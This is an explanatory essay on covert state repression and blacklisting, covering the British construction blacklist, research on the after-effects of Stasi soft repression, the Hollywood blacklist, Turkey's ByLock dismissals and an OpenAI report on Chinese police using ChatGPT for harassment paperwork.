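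Skanska blamed its use of the list largely on one former personnel director, who had said he asked only about health and safety. Its internal review first concluded that the company had taken information from the list without adding any, and Skanska later had to correct this. Carillion, in a statement reported by Your Expert Witness, said that a subsidiary had used "referencing services" but had stopped years before blacklisting became illegal. That defence has some merit for the early years, but by the end the operation was already breaking data-protection law.

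### Evidence of police involvement

Some workers who obtained their files found details that no site manager was likely to know. David Clancy, who led the raid, told an employment tribunal that he believed some of the information could only have come from the police or the security services, as HRreview's *Blacklisted workers data "came from police"* reports.

In 2012 the Blacklist Support Group, a campaign by affected workers, complained to London's Metropolitan Police. Police investigators completed a report in 2014, but the campaigners waited about four more years for a redacted copy, according to O'Driscoll (2019). In 2018 the force admitted that, on the balance of probabilities, police had supplied information to the blacklist. It also said it had no evidence of "systematic" sharing (Construction Management, *Met Police admits blacklisting involvement*).

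The main suspect is Special Branch, the part of the police that gathered political intelligence. Officers in its undercover unit, the Special Demonstration Squad, infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008. The police investigators found no evidence that these officers themselves had passed information to the blacklist. The Blacklist Support Group (2025) replies that it never accused them of this. It says the undercover reports went into Special Branch files and to MI5, the domestic security service, and that other officials then shared the contents with employers.

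The group's most specific evidence concerns a bricklayer, Brian Higgins. In November 1995 an undercover officer posing as a carpenter filed a report that listed Higgins's "main associates". An October 1996 entry in Higgins's blacklist file lists his "known associates", a phrase that Smith, who has viewed the whole blacklist, found in no other file. The wording is not identical and the similarity doesn't show how the information travelled, but together with the police admission it makes a link plausible.

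Officials considered whether targets might work out who had informed on them. In a 1983 note, MI5 recorded that a member of the Socialist Workers Party would probably lose her job with a government body. MI5 added that her party branch was big enough to keep the undercover source safe even if she guessed that her membership was the reason.

The government set up a public inquiry into undercover policing in 2015, but it has yet to settle the matter. According to Garden Court Chambers' summary, the inquiry's first interim report, in June 2023, covered the years up to 1982 and found that the squad should have been disbanded in the 1970s. The Blacklist Support Group complains that the report did not mention blacklisting. In June 2026 the inquiry disclosed that the Metropolitan Police had deliberately destroyed files, including reports on the building union Ucatt, before the inquiry could see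 them, according to the Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*.

The inquiry finished its open hearings on the squad in September 2026. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry* lists closing statements for February 2027 and another interim report for later that year. That report should cover the period when the Consulting Association operated. But the Home Office has been consulting on the inquiry's future since the summer, and The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* warns that the inquiry may not be allowed to finish.

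## What covert disruption and blacklisting did to people

The Stasi's files end with the regime, so they don't cover its targets' later lives. Psychiatrists and psychologists have since examined people who went through quiet repression in East Germany. Economists have compared places where the Stasi had many informers with places where it had few. For blacklists, the clearest figures come from Hollywood, where researchers could follow careers from film to film.

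### Mental illness without a prison sentence

Researchers had long studied East Germany's political prisoners but knew little about people the state had persecuted by other means. For *Observed, pursued, disintegrated*, Spitzer, Ulrich and colleagues (2007) gave a standardised psychiatric interview to 74 people who had experienced surveillance, deliberate indiscretions, arranged failure at work and other kinds of exclusion. They found at least one mental disorder in 60 percent of the group. Mood disorders such as depression were the most common, and 38 percent had had one at some point in their lives. Somatoform disorders, in which people have bodily symptoms that doctors can't fully explain, affected 28 percent, and anxiety disorders 23 percent.

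Mental illness was more common in this sample than in the general population and about as common as it was among former political prisoners. Only anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more frequent among the prisoners. The difference in PTSD makes sense because doctors normally diagnose it only after something like a violent attack or a threat to life, not after a rumour or a lost promotion.

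The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 74 people, chance alone could move the 60 percent figure by about 11 points in either direction. The figure for mood disorders also includes anyone whose illness began before the repression.

### The Jena comparison

In *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression*, Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied what effects of soft repression remain in the body after three decades. Between 2022 and 2024 they examined 100 former East German citizens aged 50 to 78, recruited through flyers, local newspapers and community groups. Forty-nine reported at least two experiences of soft repression, such as surveillance, denunciation or harassment at work, and 51 reported none. The two groups were similar in age, gender and region, and neither included former political prisoners.

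After one participant applied to leave East Germany, another car was always nearby wherever the participant parked, and the participant's children were constantly harassed at school. On a trip to Berlin, people in a Stasi car pulled the family inside and questioned each of them separately. The family could readily notice all of this, so the study's "soft repression" includes open intimidation as well as covert disruption.

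The team's earlier paper on the same volunteers found more symptoms of anxiety, depression and trauma in the repression group. Their blood also contained more interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation, which researchers have linked to chronic stress. But levels of C-reactive protein, another marker of inflammation, did not differ between the groups.

The paper also looked at telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which tend to shorten with age. Their average length was the same in both groups. Within the repression group, people with more support from friends and family had longer telomeres, which might mean that support protects against some of the damage. But this was the only significant result among nine such tests. Even if none of the nine relationships were real, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result.

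For the 2026 paper, the volunteers took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to provoke stress in a laboratory. After five minutes of anticipation, each person spent five minutes in a mock job interview and five doing mental arithmetic, in front of two people trained to give no feedback. Marheinecke and her colleagues expected the repression group to release less of the stress hormone cortisol, because decades of strain can make the system that produces it less responsive.

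They found no such difference. Cortisol rose clearly in 72 percent of the repression group and 65 percent of the control group, a gap that chance could easily explain. Heart rate and its variability didn't differ either, though the team lost about 40 percent of the heart data to poor signals. The repression group reported more stress over the whole session, but the test didn't raise their stress significantly more than the control group's.

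Many of the people most likely to show damage did not take the stress test. Twenty of the 49 people in the repression group missed it, compared with four of the 51 controls. Ten of the twenty were physically ill, and the other ten declined because they felt psychologically unstable or for personal reasons. These twenty had more symptoms of stress, anxiety, depression and trauma than the control group, while the 29 who took the test did not differ from the controls on any of these measures. The higher average distress in the earlier paper therefore came largely from people who did not take the stress test.

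Because of current mental illness, the team had already turned away 12 people from the repression group but only one control. Several of those who came said the bare, dark basement room reminded them of Stasi interrogations. After testing eight people from each group, the researchers moved to a larger, brighter room and gave participants more information in advance. With so many of the most distressed people absent, the test can't show that soft repression leaves the body's stress response intact.

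The amount of repression people reported does not explain who was still unwell. The 20 who missed the test reported about as much repression as the 29 who took it. Marheinecke and colleagues suggest that people active in the opposition may have expected reprisals and understood them as part of a struggle, while people who didn't know why they had been targeted were left with doubt and shame. They have not yet tested this explanation.

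### How far to trust the clinical findings

Relying on volunteers can bias any research of this kind. A flyer that asks for people who suffered repression will probably attract those who still think about it, which would exaggerate the average harm. Turning away the most ill has the opposite effect. In their account of the study's design, Marheinecke and colleagues thought their sample probably lacked both the most and the least affected people, so it is hard to say whether the study overstates or understates the average harm.

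*The impact of political marginalization in the former German Democratic Republic* (McLaren, Fleischer and colleagues, 2025) used data from a general health study of randomly selected Leipzig residents rather than recruiting people because of their past. Of 2,875 people, 230 said they had suffered persecution, imprisonment or other disadvantages in East Germany because of their convictions. The researchers matched them by age and gender with 230 people who said they had not.

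The differences were smaller than the clinical studies might suggest. Men who reported such treatment scored 0.6 points higher on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21. Women who reported it scored 2.1 points lower on a life satisfaction scale from 5 to 35. There was no clear difference in women's anxiety or men's life satisfaction. Leaving out the few who had been in prison barely changed the results.

Self-reports can be biased even in a randomly selected sample, because an anxious or unhappy person may be more likely to blame past disappointments on the state. The Jena team also relied on self-reports and did not ask for Stasi files as proof.

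Self-report can also hide harm. The teacher in the invented example doesn't know that anyone arranged her misfortunes, so a study like the one in Jena would put her in the control group. Any real victims in that group would make the two groups look more alike, and the best-concealed cases are the most likely to end up there.

Memory can also distort the evidence. Medical Xpress' *Traumatic consequences long after fall of the Berlin Wall* (2012) reports on a study that assessed former political prisoners twice after their release. They tended to remember their earlier condition as worse than it had been, although they judged their current state more realistically. The share with acute depression also quadrupled between the two assessments, to 41 percent. Someone's health thirty years after repression may therefore partly reflect ageing, unemployment after 1990 or other later troubles.

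Such troubles are less likely to have affected the results of an earlier study, reported in 1994, only four years after East Germany ceased to exist. According to Marheinecke and colleagues, the researchers found restlessness, poor sleep and heavy sweating among people affected by soft repression, along with high rates of recurrent depression, PTSD and anxiety disorders.

The finding that some people suffered lasting harm is therefore well supported, because it appears in studies from different decades and in a sample of people who were not recruited because of their past. It is much less certain how much of each person's illness came from repression, and none of these studies separates the effects of rumours, surveillance and blocked careers.

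People who seek treatment may also face stigma from health workers. In *Stigmatisation of survivors of political persecution in the GDR* (Schott, Blume and colleagues, 2025), 1,357 German health workers read about a patient with anxiety, mood swings and headaches. The patient had either lost a friend in a car accident or been denied a university place by the state and later imprisoned after an escape. Health workers who read the political version held more negative and fewer positive stereotypes about the patient. Because that version included prison, they might respond differently to people who suffered only quiet repression.

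### How many East Germans report repression

Surveys suggest that soft repression, broadly defined, was common. Marheinecke and colleagues cite one in which around 10 percent of former East German citizens reported it. If the same share held across the whole population of nearly 17 million, soft repression affected about 1.7 million people, more than 300 times the official estimate of how many people Zersetzung lastingly harmed.

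The gap is so large because the surveys ask about much more than tailored campaigns. *The long arm of repression* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,805 people who had grown up in East Germany. Fifteen percent said they had experienced repression themselves, and another 29 percent knew of it through family or friends. The answer options included imprisonment, disadvantages at school or work, and restrictions on opinion, religion or movement. East Germany restricted almost everyone's movement, so people must have differed in what they thought worth reporting.

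Among people who reported personal repression, 21 percent had received psychotherapy since reunification, compared with 9 percent of those who reported no repression. The link remained after the researchers controlled for education, income and current symptoms. It may still have causes other than the repression, such as a greater willingness to talk about the past.

### What a dense network of informers did to trust and income

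Repression can also affect people who were never targets. If neighbours suspect that any one of them might be an informer, they have reason to keep their distance. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019; published in an economics journal in 2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch looked for lasting effects of this suspicion by combining county records of Stasi informers with a survey that followed East Germans from 1990 onwards.

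Simply comparing counties could mislead. If people in heavily watched counties trusted others less, informers might have been the cause. But the Stasi might also have recruited more informers where people were already suspicious of one another or hostile to the state.

To separate the two explanations, the economists used how the Stasi was organised. East Germany made its laws and policies centrally, so its districts had little power of their own. But each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, and some built much denser networks of informers than others. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar economies and histories but different numbers of informers.

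Lichter and his co-authors compared people within these pairs of counties. In simplified form, their equation was:

outcome = a + b × informer density + controls + county-pair effect + error

The outcome might be a person's trust or income, and b is the effect of having more informers. The county-pair effect removes whatever the two neighbouring counties have in common.

A county might still have had more informers for a local reason, such as a troublesome factory. The economists therefore predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the differences that this prediction explained. A troublesome factory in one county doesn't change the average for the others, so these differences should reflect the habits of the district office. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable.

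They also checked whether the paired counties differed before East Germany existed. Informer density in the 1980s did not predict election turnout, extremist voting, unemployment or self-employment in 1933. With only 102 observations, the check could have missed small differences. Still, the result makes it less likely that the Stasi was merely responding to older differences between the counties.

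The average county had 38 active informers for every 10,000 residents. An increase of about 14 per 10,000, or one standard deviation, reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Lichter and colleagues measured trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the informers had stopped reporting. The same increase also lowered monthly income by about €84 among people in work, which they compare to the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling. It raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

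This is stronger evidence of cause than the clinical studies offer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quiet repression. A district office with more informers may also have arrested more people or intimidated them more openly, and the estimate includes those effects too. Lower education explains much of the income loss, which the economists connect to lower trust. The Stasi also kept some suspects out of university, so blocked careers may have directly caused part of the damage.

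Evidence of economic harm to the targets themselves is mixed. Deter (2020) found that the transition from socialism benefited political dissidents and victims of repression, while former Communist elites lost income, employment and life satisfaction. *The long arm of repression* found that people who reported repression had higher incomes and more education than those who didn't. Some targets may have recovered after 1990, once the state stopped holding them back, but this would not make up for the years they had already lost.

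### Hollywood and guilt by association

From the late 1940s, American film studios refused to employ people accused of communist ties. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) puts the number of accused film professionals in the hundreds. The studios had no single list. According to the history website Bunk, they took names from the indexes to hearings of the House Un-American Activities Committee, a congressional committee that investigated alleged communists. They also used more than 300 names collected by the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, and 151 from *Red Channels*, a list compiled by a firm that three former FBI agents had founded.

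Unlike the British card index, much of the Hollywood blacklist was public. Accused people could find out about the accusation and knew that to have it removed, they had to apologise before the committee, praise its work and name other people. The committee's informers were coached to name as many people as possible. Anyone who had worked with an accused person therefore had reason to fear being named next, and cautious producers had reason to avoid both the accused and their colleagues.

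The sociologists Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists in American feature films from 1945 to 1960 who were not blacklisted but had worked with someone who later was. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) reports that these artists' chances of finding work fell by 13 percent. The drop was 20 percent for actors who had worked with a writer who was later blacklisted. Working together on a single film was enough to hurt an artist's chances, and even successful artists were affected.

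The result is more convincing because these artists had worked with the accused person before the accusation, so they hadn't chosen to associate with someone in disgrace. But some of the fall may simply have come from losing a useful contact. A writer who can no longer work can't recommend an actor for the next film, even if no producer thinks less of the actor. People with similar politics may also have tended to work together, which could have made producers suspicious of the actor for other reasons.

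East Germany, like Hollywood, punished people for their associations. Lichter and colleagues describe collective punishment there, with relatives of dissidents regularly getting into trouble. The damage may also last longer for associates. Negro, Williams and colleagues (2021) propose that when a stigmatised group starts to regain acceptance, the stigma fades more slowly for people who were only connected to it. An accused writer can deny the accusation or apologise, but an actor who has stopped getting offers may not know there is an accusation to respond to.

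### Whether the targets fell silent

The Stasi wanted its critics to stop, but making them ill did not necessarily achieve that. The clinical studies measured health and did not compare people's political activity before and after repression. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* reviews psychological research that suggests repression could have opposite effects. It can make people feel powerless and depressed, which tends to discourage action. But people who lose a freedom often become more determined to get it back.

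The best evidence of political withdrawal comes from comparing counties. Lichter and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and reduced their interest and involvement in politics. These effects appeared under a democratic government, when voting carried no risk. But these are effects on whole communities, so they can't show whether a rumour silenced a particular dissident or whether a prison sentence would have done so more effectively.

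Marheinecke and colleagues also cite studies from several countries, including Hong Kong, Zimbabwe and Colombia, that link soft repression to self-censorship, withdrawal from politics or emigration. If they are right that committed activists cope better because they expect reprisals, covert pressure may deter people on the edges of a movement more than its leaders. That could be enough for a government that mainly wants to keep the movement small.

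To measure how well each method worked, researchers would need to compare critics the Stasi targeted with that method to similar critics it left alone. This is difficult because the Stasi chose people for their activity and often used several methods at once. The effects of blacklisting are also hard to measure from the British cards, which record who was turned down for work but not whether those people, or anyone who worked with them, stopped complaining about safety.

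## Turkey's mass dismissals and the ByLock list

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed 125,678 public employees, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019). That is about 39 times the 3,213 people on the British blacklist when investigators seized it. The government dismissed the employees by name in emergency decrees. Officials could dismiss someone for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and courts came to treat being on a list of its users as evidence of membership in an armed organisation.

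Most of this happened openly. By the end of 2017 Turkey had also jailed more than 50,000 people pending trial, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017). Those arrests make it impossible to tell how the dismissals alone affected political life. But prosecutors publicly admitted thousands of errors in the list, and an international court examined how officials had compiled and used it.

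### Dismissal by decree

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army bombarded the parliament building and fired on demonstrators. The government said more than 250 people died and blamed the movement around Fetullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose followers were active in education, business and the civil service. Turkish officials call the movement a terrorist organisation, FETÖ/PDY.

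A single decree on 1 September, less than seven weeks after the coup, dismissed 50,875 civil servants. More than half came from the education ministry, and most of those were teachers, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The decree covered anyone officials considered to belong to, or have links with, a terrorist organisation or another group deemed a threat to national security. It dismissed them directly, with no separate administrative decision.

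Alleging a link to the movement is much easier than alleging a crime. In *Turkey* (2018), Amnesty International found that officials had counted deposits in a certain bank, membership of certain unions or the download of a particular app as evidence of links, without further proof. After a visit in September 2016, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner wrote that few Turkish citizens could have avoided all dealings with the movement.

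Unlike the British construction workers, the people named in the decrees knew they had lost their jobs because of a government decision. But the decrees were public, so any private employer could look up an applicant's name. The emergency measures also cancelled scholarships and stripped some retired personnel of their ranks. Another decree closed 1,125 associations and 19 trade unions, which left some people without the organisation that might have defended them.

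Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a public school in the city of Kayseri. The authorities suspended him a week after the coup and then dismissed him by decree. The criminal inquiry began with people the state had already removed. On 29 July the local prosecutor asked the police to find out whether the teachers removed in Kayseri had links to the movement, check their social media and take witness statements.

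In September the police reported on 147 teachers and described Yalçınkaya as a ByLock user, without explaining how they knew. A later report classified him as an "orange" user but did not explain the colour. The other evidence included an anonymous phone call, an account at a bank that officials connected with the movement, and his membership of a union and an association, both of which had been legal. He said he had opened the account to receive his pay for a school project. A court convicted him in March 2017.

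### The case for treating ByLock as the movement's own app

ByLock appeared in Google's app store in early 2014. Turkey's National Intelligence Agency (MİT) gained access to its main server in Lithuania in early 2016, before the coup. The agency concluded that only members of the Gülen movement used the app.

Some of MİT's reasons concerned the app's design. ByLock users could not search for one another by name and had to exchange codes before they could talk, which MİT thought suited an organisation of small cells. They did not have to confirm their accounts by text message or email. Nearly all Google searches for the app came from Turkey.

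The messages and the early users are stronger evidence. The agency recovered about 17 million messages and 3 million emails, and classed some 15 million of the messages and 2 million of the emails as the movement's business. Police later identified 53 of the first 100 users. One was Gülen's private secretary, and 15 were former police intelligence officers on trial for illegal phone tapping. Several suspects told investigators that their superiors in the movement had instructed them to install the app.

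Two Turkish forensic experts disputed the agency's conclusion in a report that Yalçınkaya's lawyers submitted. They pointed out that anyone could download ByLock, that other messaging apps had similar features, and that case files contained many messages unrelated to the movement. They are right that the app's design proves little, but the other evidence gives good reason to think the movement promoted ByLock and supplied many, probably most, of its users.

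That still doesn't prove that a particular user belonged to an armed organisation. The movement had operated openly for decades, and in 2008 Turkey's Court of Cassation, its highest criminal court, upheld Gülen's acquittal on a charge of founding a terrorist organisation. Some suspects said they had received religious messages and discussion topics through the app.

In 2017 the same court nevertheless ruled that the date, origin and number of a person's connections were enough to show that the person was part of the ByLock system. The content of the messages could help establish the person's rank in the organisation. Turkut and Yıldız (2024), in *ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey*, report that courts treated use of the app alone as enough for a conviction.

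The government later argued that using ByLock showed someone had already joined the organisation's hierarchy, and was not itself the crime. It said nobody without a link to the movement could have obtained and used the app. At the hearing on Yalçınkaya's case, the government admitted it didn't know how he had obtained the app.

Police finished a detailed report on his account in October 2020, more than three years after his conviction. The account had six contacts and had sent one message, in which the writer greeted a teacher and introduced himself as Yüksel Yalçınkaya. It had received a two-word greeting from another teacher. Neither greeting had anything to do with a coup. The account had also received emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government. Yalçınkaya denied ever using ByLock, but the message suggests that the police had matched the account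 to the right man.

### How officials built the list

The matching was simple data processing and needed no modern AI. MİT's data from the server showed that ByLock had used nine internet addresses. Officials searched the records of Turkish internet providers for connections to those addresses. They then matched the addresses at the Turkish end of those connections to mobile and home internet subscribers.

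A subscriber is the person with the contract, who may not be the person using the phone. Some users connected through a VPN, a service that makes traffic appear to come from another country. The providers' records revealed them only if they had connected before they started using a VPN or while it briefly failed, so the most careful users were the hardest to find through these records. A connection showed only that a device had contacted the server, not why.

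Officials revised the list more than once, and the March 2017 version had 129,862 users. News reports gave a figure of 215,000. Experts commissioned by the authorities later explained that this was the number of registrations on the server, not the number of people.

Defendants could hardly check the result. The authorities refused to give them the raw data, saying it contained information about other suspects. When prosecutors received the data in December 2016, officials recorded a hash value, a code calculated from a file that can reveal later changes to it. But MİT had already held the data for months, and the hash could not reveal changes made during that time. A Dutch IT company examined the agency's report for another case and found that it contained no hash values or handling records that would let an outsider verify the data.

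### The 11,480 false matches

On 27 December 2017, Ankara's chief prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 mobile numbers had connected to ByLock without their users' knowledge, the news site Bianet reported. Software called Mor Beyin, or "Purple Brain", had secretly directed users of certain other apps, mostly with Islamic content, to the ByLock server. Officials removed those numbers from the list the next day.

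Prosecutors said the movement had created the software to hide its real users among innocent people, the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported in *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017). If so, the movement could add strangers to the government's list because officials relied so heavily on records of connections.

The false matches amount to about 9 percent of the March 2017 list. The true error rate was probably higher, since this figure includes only one kind of mistake, which officials had found and acknowledged. Even with a 1 percent error rate, about 1,300 people would have been on the list by mistake.

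Some of the 11,480 were in jail. The chief prosecutor said he would seek the release of about 1,000 people if there was no other evidence against them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation*. Emre İper, a newspaper accountant caught up in the error, had by then spent 266 days in jail, according to Bianet.

Investigators could sometimes have tested a match by examining the phone. *The Taner Kılıç Prosecution* (2017) describes two examinations of the phone of Taner Kılıç, who chaired Amnesty International's Turkish section. Amnesty commissioned one from a Turkish expert and the other from SecureWorks, a technology company, and neither found any trace of ByLock. Amnesty had a stake in the result, but the prosecution had presented no forensic report showing that Kılıç had downloaded or used the app.

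Turkish courts eventually asked for more evidence than a connection to ByLock. In April 2019, more than two years after MİT gave prosecutors the first version of the list, the Court of Cassation overturned a conviction because investigators had not found the defendant's ByLock user number. Without it, they could not rule out an accidental connection.

### Appeals against dismissal

The *Decree-Law on Establishment of the Inquiry Commission*, which Turkey's Council of Ministers adopted in January 2017, provided for a commission to review the dismissals. The commission did not start deciding cases until that December, nearly 16 months after an earlier decree dismissed 50,875 people.

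By August 2019 the commission had accepted about 6,700 appeals and rejected 77,600. By October 2020 it had accepted 12,680 and rejected 97,570, with 16,050 still pending, according to figures reported by Sevencan. That means 11.5 percent of decided appeals had succeeded. A person whose appeal succeeded that autumn could have been out of their post for four years.

The success rate doesn't measure how many dismissals were wrong. Amnesty's Andrew Gardner called the commission "a de facto rubber stamp", and if that is fair, the review left many mistakes uncorrected. The figures also include people whose dismissal had nothing to do with ByLock. Alan's *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications* describes four academics who waited about five years before the commission refused their applications. They belonged to a group known for a petition against military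 operations in Kurdish areas, which more than 2,000 academics had signed months before the coup.

People whose appeals failed had 60 days to go to one of four administrative courts in Ankara, according to Bianet.

### The Yalçınkaya judgment and what followed

In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rule against punishment without law and Yalçınkaya's rights to a fair trial and freedom of association. Turkish judges had treated ByLock use as proof of guilt almost automatically, without establishing that he personally had the knowledge and intent the offence required. The court also found that they had given no reasons for withholding the raw data and had not addressed basic doubts about its reliability.

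The ruling concerned Turkish courts' use of the list to decide who belonged to an armed organisation. Even if every entry had been correct, the list could only have shown who used ByLock. The 11,480 false matches were a separate problem, caused by officials misreading a connection.

The court told Turkey to fix the problem throughout its legal system. About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting, and many more could follow because the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, according to the court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023). Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, said the court was unable to rule impartially, Daily Sabah reported in *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*.

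The court has since decided similar cases in large groups. In July 2025 it found violations in a case that combined 239 applications, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025). Three judgments that December covered 2,420 people according to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026), or slightly more according to MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases*. On 29 September 2026 the court ruled in favour of another 947 people, as Samanyolu Haber, a news site linked to the Gülen movement, reported in *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026).

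In *Aybek and Others v. Türkiye* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights rejected 21 ByLock cases because the applicants filed too late, without considering whether the convictions were fair.

The European Court of Human Rights can find a violation, but it relies on Turkish courts to reopen the case. After the September 2026 rulings, the independent MP Mustafa Yeneroğlu called for a law allowing retrials for people convicted over ByLock, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026). He also urged Turkey's Constitutional Court, which had accepted the ByLock evidence in 2020, to reconsider.

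## A Chinese police harassment programme recorded in ChatGPT logs

Chinese police appear to have added language models to a programme that harasses critics at home and abroad. The evidence is mainly one person's requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in detail.

A ChatGPT user regularly asked the chatbot to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents, human-rights groups and foreign politicians. Much of this activity is transnational repression, meaning a government's pressure on critics who live abroad. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, links the user to Chinese law enforcement but does not name the person or explain how it made the link. It banned the account and published its findings on 25 February 2026.

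Like the Stasi's files, the status reports were apparently internal documents whose writers had reason to exaggerate their success. Readers also have to trust OpenAI, which chose what to publish and benefits from showing that its model refuses such work. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that the company has evidence of only one account.

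### The size the user claimed

In one report, the user said 300 operators in their province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. If each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions had a team that large, there would be 9,300 operators, but OpenAI concludes only that there are at least hundreds.

The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake or directed by the operation, that had published millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which supports one of the targets, attributes the accounts and platforms to a single province, but OpenAI's text ties only the 300 operators to a province.

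At different times the user mentioned more than 100 tactics, sorted by theme. Some were ordinary propaganda, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts. Others, such as spreading false stories about critics and stoking tensions within dissident communities, closely resemble those on the Stasi's 1976 list. The user's reports also listed targets' mental health as something to attack.

### Claims that match public traces

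OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for activity that resembled the user's claims. According to one claim, operators had tried to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by pretending he was dead. The user said they had made a false obituary and gravestone photographs, then posted them in large numbers. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such rumours had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI also found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August 2023.

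So the hoax happened, but the match doesn't prove who was behind it, because the user could have read the news report. OpenAI also could not tie the X account to a particular operation.

Another target was Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to his tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that his answers broke the platform's rules. The user also said the operators had created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies.

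In late November 2025, X was indeed restricting Hui's account, and a search for his name showed several imitation accounts above his real one. Some listed an email address and phone number that his real profile did not, possibly to expose him to more harassment. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, and X might have restricted the account for another reason.

If the user's account is true, the operators got an American company to punish a Chinese critic. Such a target sees a notice about the platform's rules but no sign that a government was involved. The teacher in the invented example lost her blog's account in much the same way.

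The user also described fake accounts on Bluesky, a smaller competitor of X, that posed as leading dissidents before the dissidents could establish themselves there. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts imitating Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. It also found smaller batches imitating Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's main training school, and Li Ying, who posts on X as "Teacher Li". Five unconnected people are unlikely to have created imitations of Hui on the same day, so the shared date is good evidence of coordination, though not of police involvement.

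The link to the police is stronger for a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and OpenAI found a site with that phrase in its logo. In 2024, the company had connected the site to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that originated in China. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023.

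One smear involved Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Wang had already been accused of sexual abuse, and according to the user, operators then invented claims that connected him and two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites, apparently from mid-2023 onwards, that always named the same three people together. The Stasi's directive had recommended a similar mixture of checkable facts and inventions. Here the checkable fact was that Wang had been accused, whether or not the accusation was true.

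### Claims that rest on the user's word

The tactics closest to quiet repression are also the hardest to check. The user wrote that officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in their home town. An employer who believes such an accusation has no reason to publish it, and the suspect may never hear of it. OpenAI reports no public trace of these tactics.

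In one case, according to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. They photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. To the relatives, the posters would have looked like the work of hostile neighbours, and the critic would have seen that speaking out had consequences for the family.

The user said operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official as saying operators had forged documents from a US county court to try to get a platform to remove content. They hadn't completed the attempt, but the official thought it showed potential.

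Some campaigns combined visible and hidden pressure. The user described more than 50 fake accounts that posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan account on X, sent its owner terrorist images in private messages and filed false complaints. Anyone can look for the comments, but only the owner and the platform can see the private messages. The user also suggested that some of the complaints had included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence.

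These claims are plausible because they resemble accusations from a separate investigation. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass critics, hacking into livestreams and publishing a dissident's personal information. Those allegations don't confirm any particular poster or phone call in the user's reports.

The programme also relied on open repression. In one update, the user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. As in East Germany, a target who gets a strange warning or loses a job knows the police can do worse.

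### What the AI did

In the updates, the user referred to systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. Most of it apparently ran on open-weight models installed on the teams' own machines. In one monthly report, the user said teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models from China, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

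"Experimented" could mean anything from a brief trial to daily use, and OpenAI could not confirm the claim. An earlier case makes the claim more believable. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for tools that monitor social media. The tools ran on other developers' models.

ChatGPT mostly did clerical work. It edited the status reports, and the posts that investigators found online didn't appear to come from it. Lyngaas' CNN report, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compares the official's use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary. Stasi officers also had a lot of paperwork, so a tool that only helps with reports could still save time.

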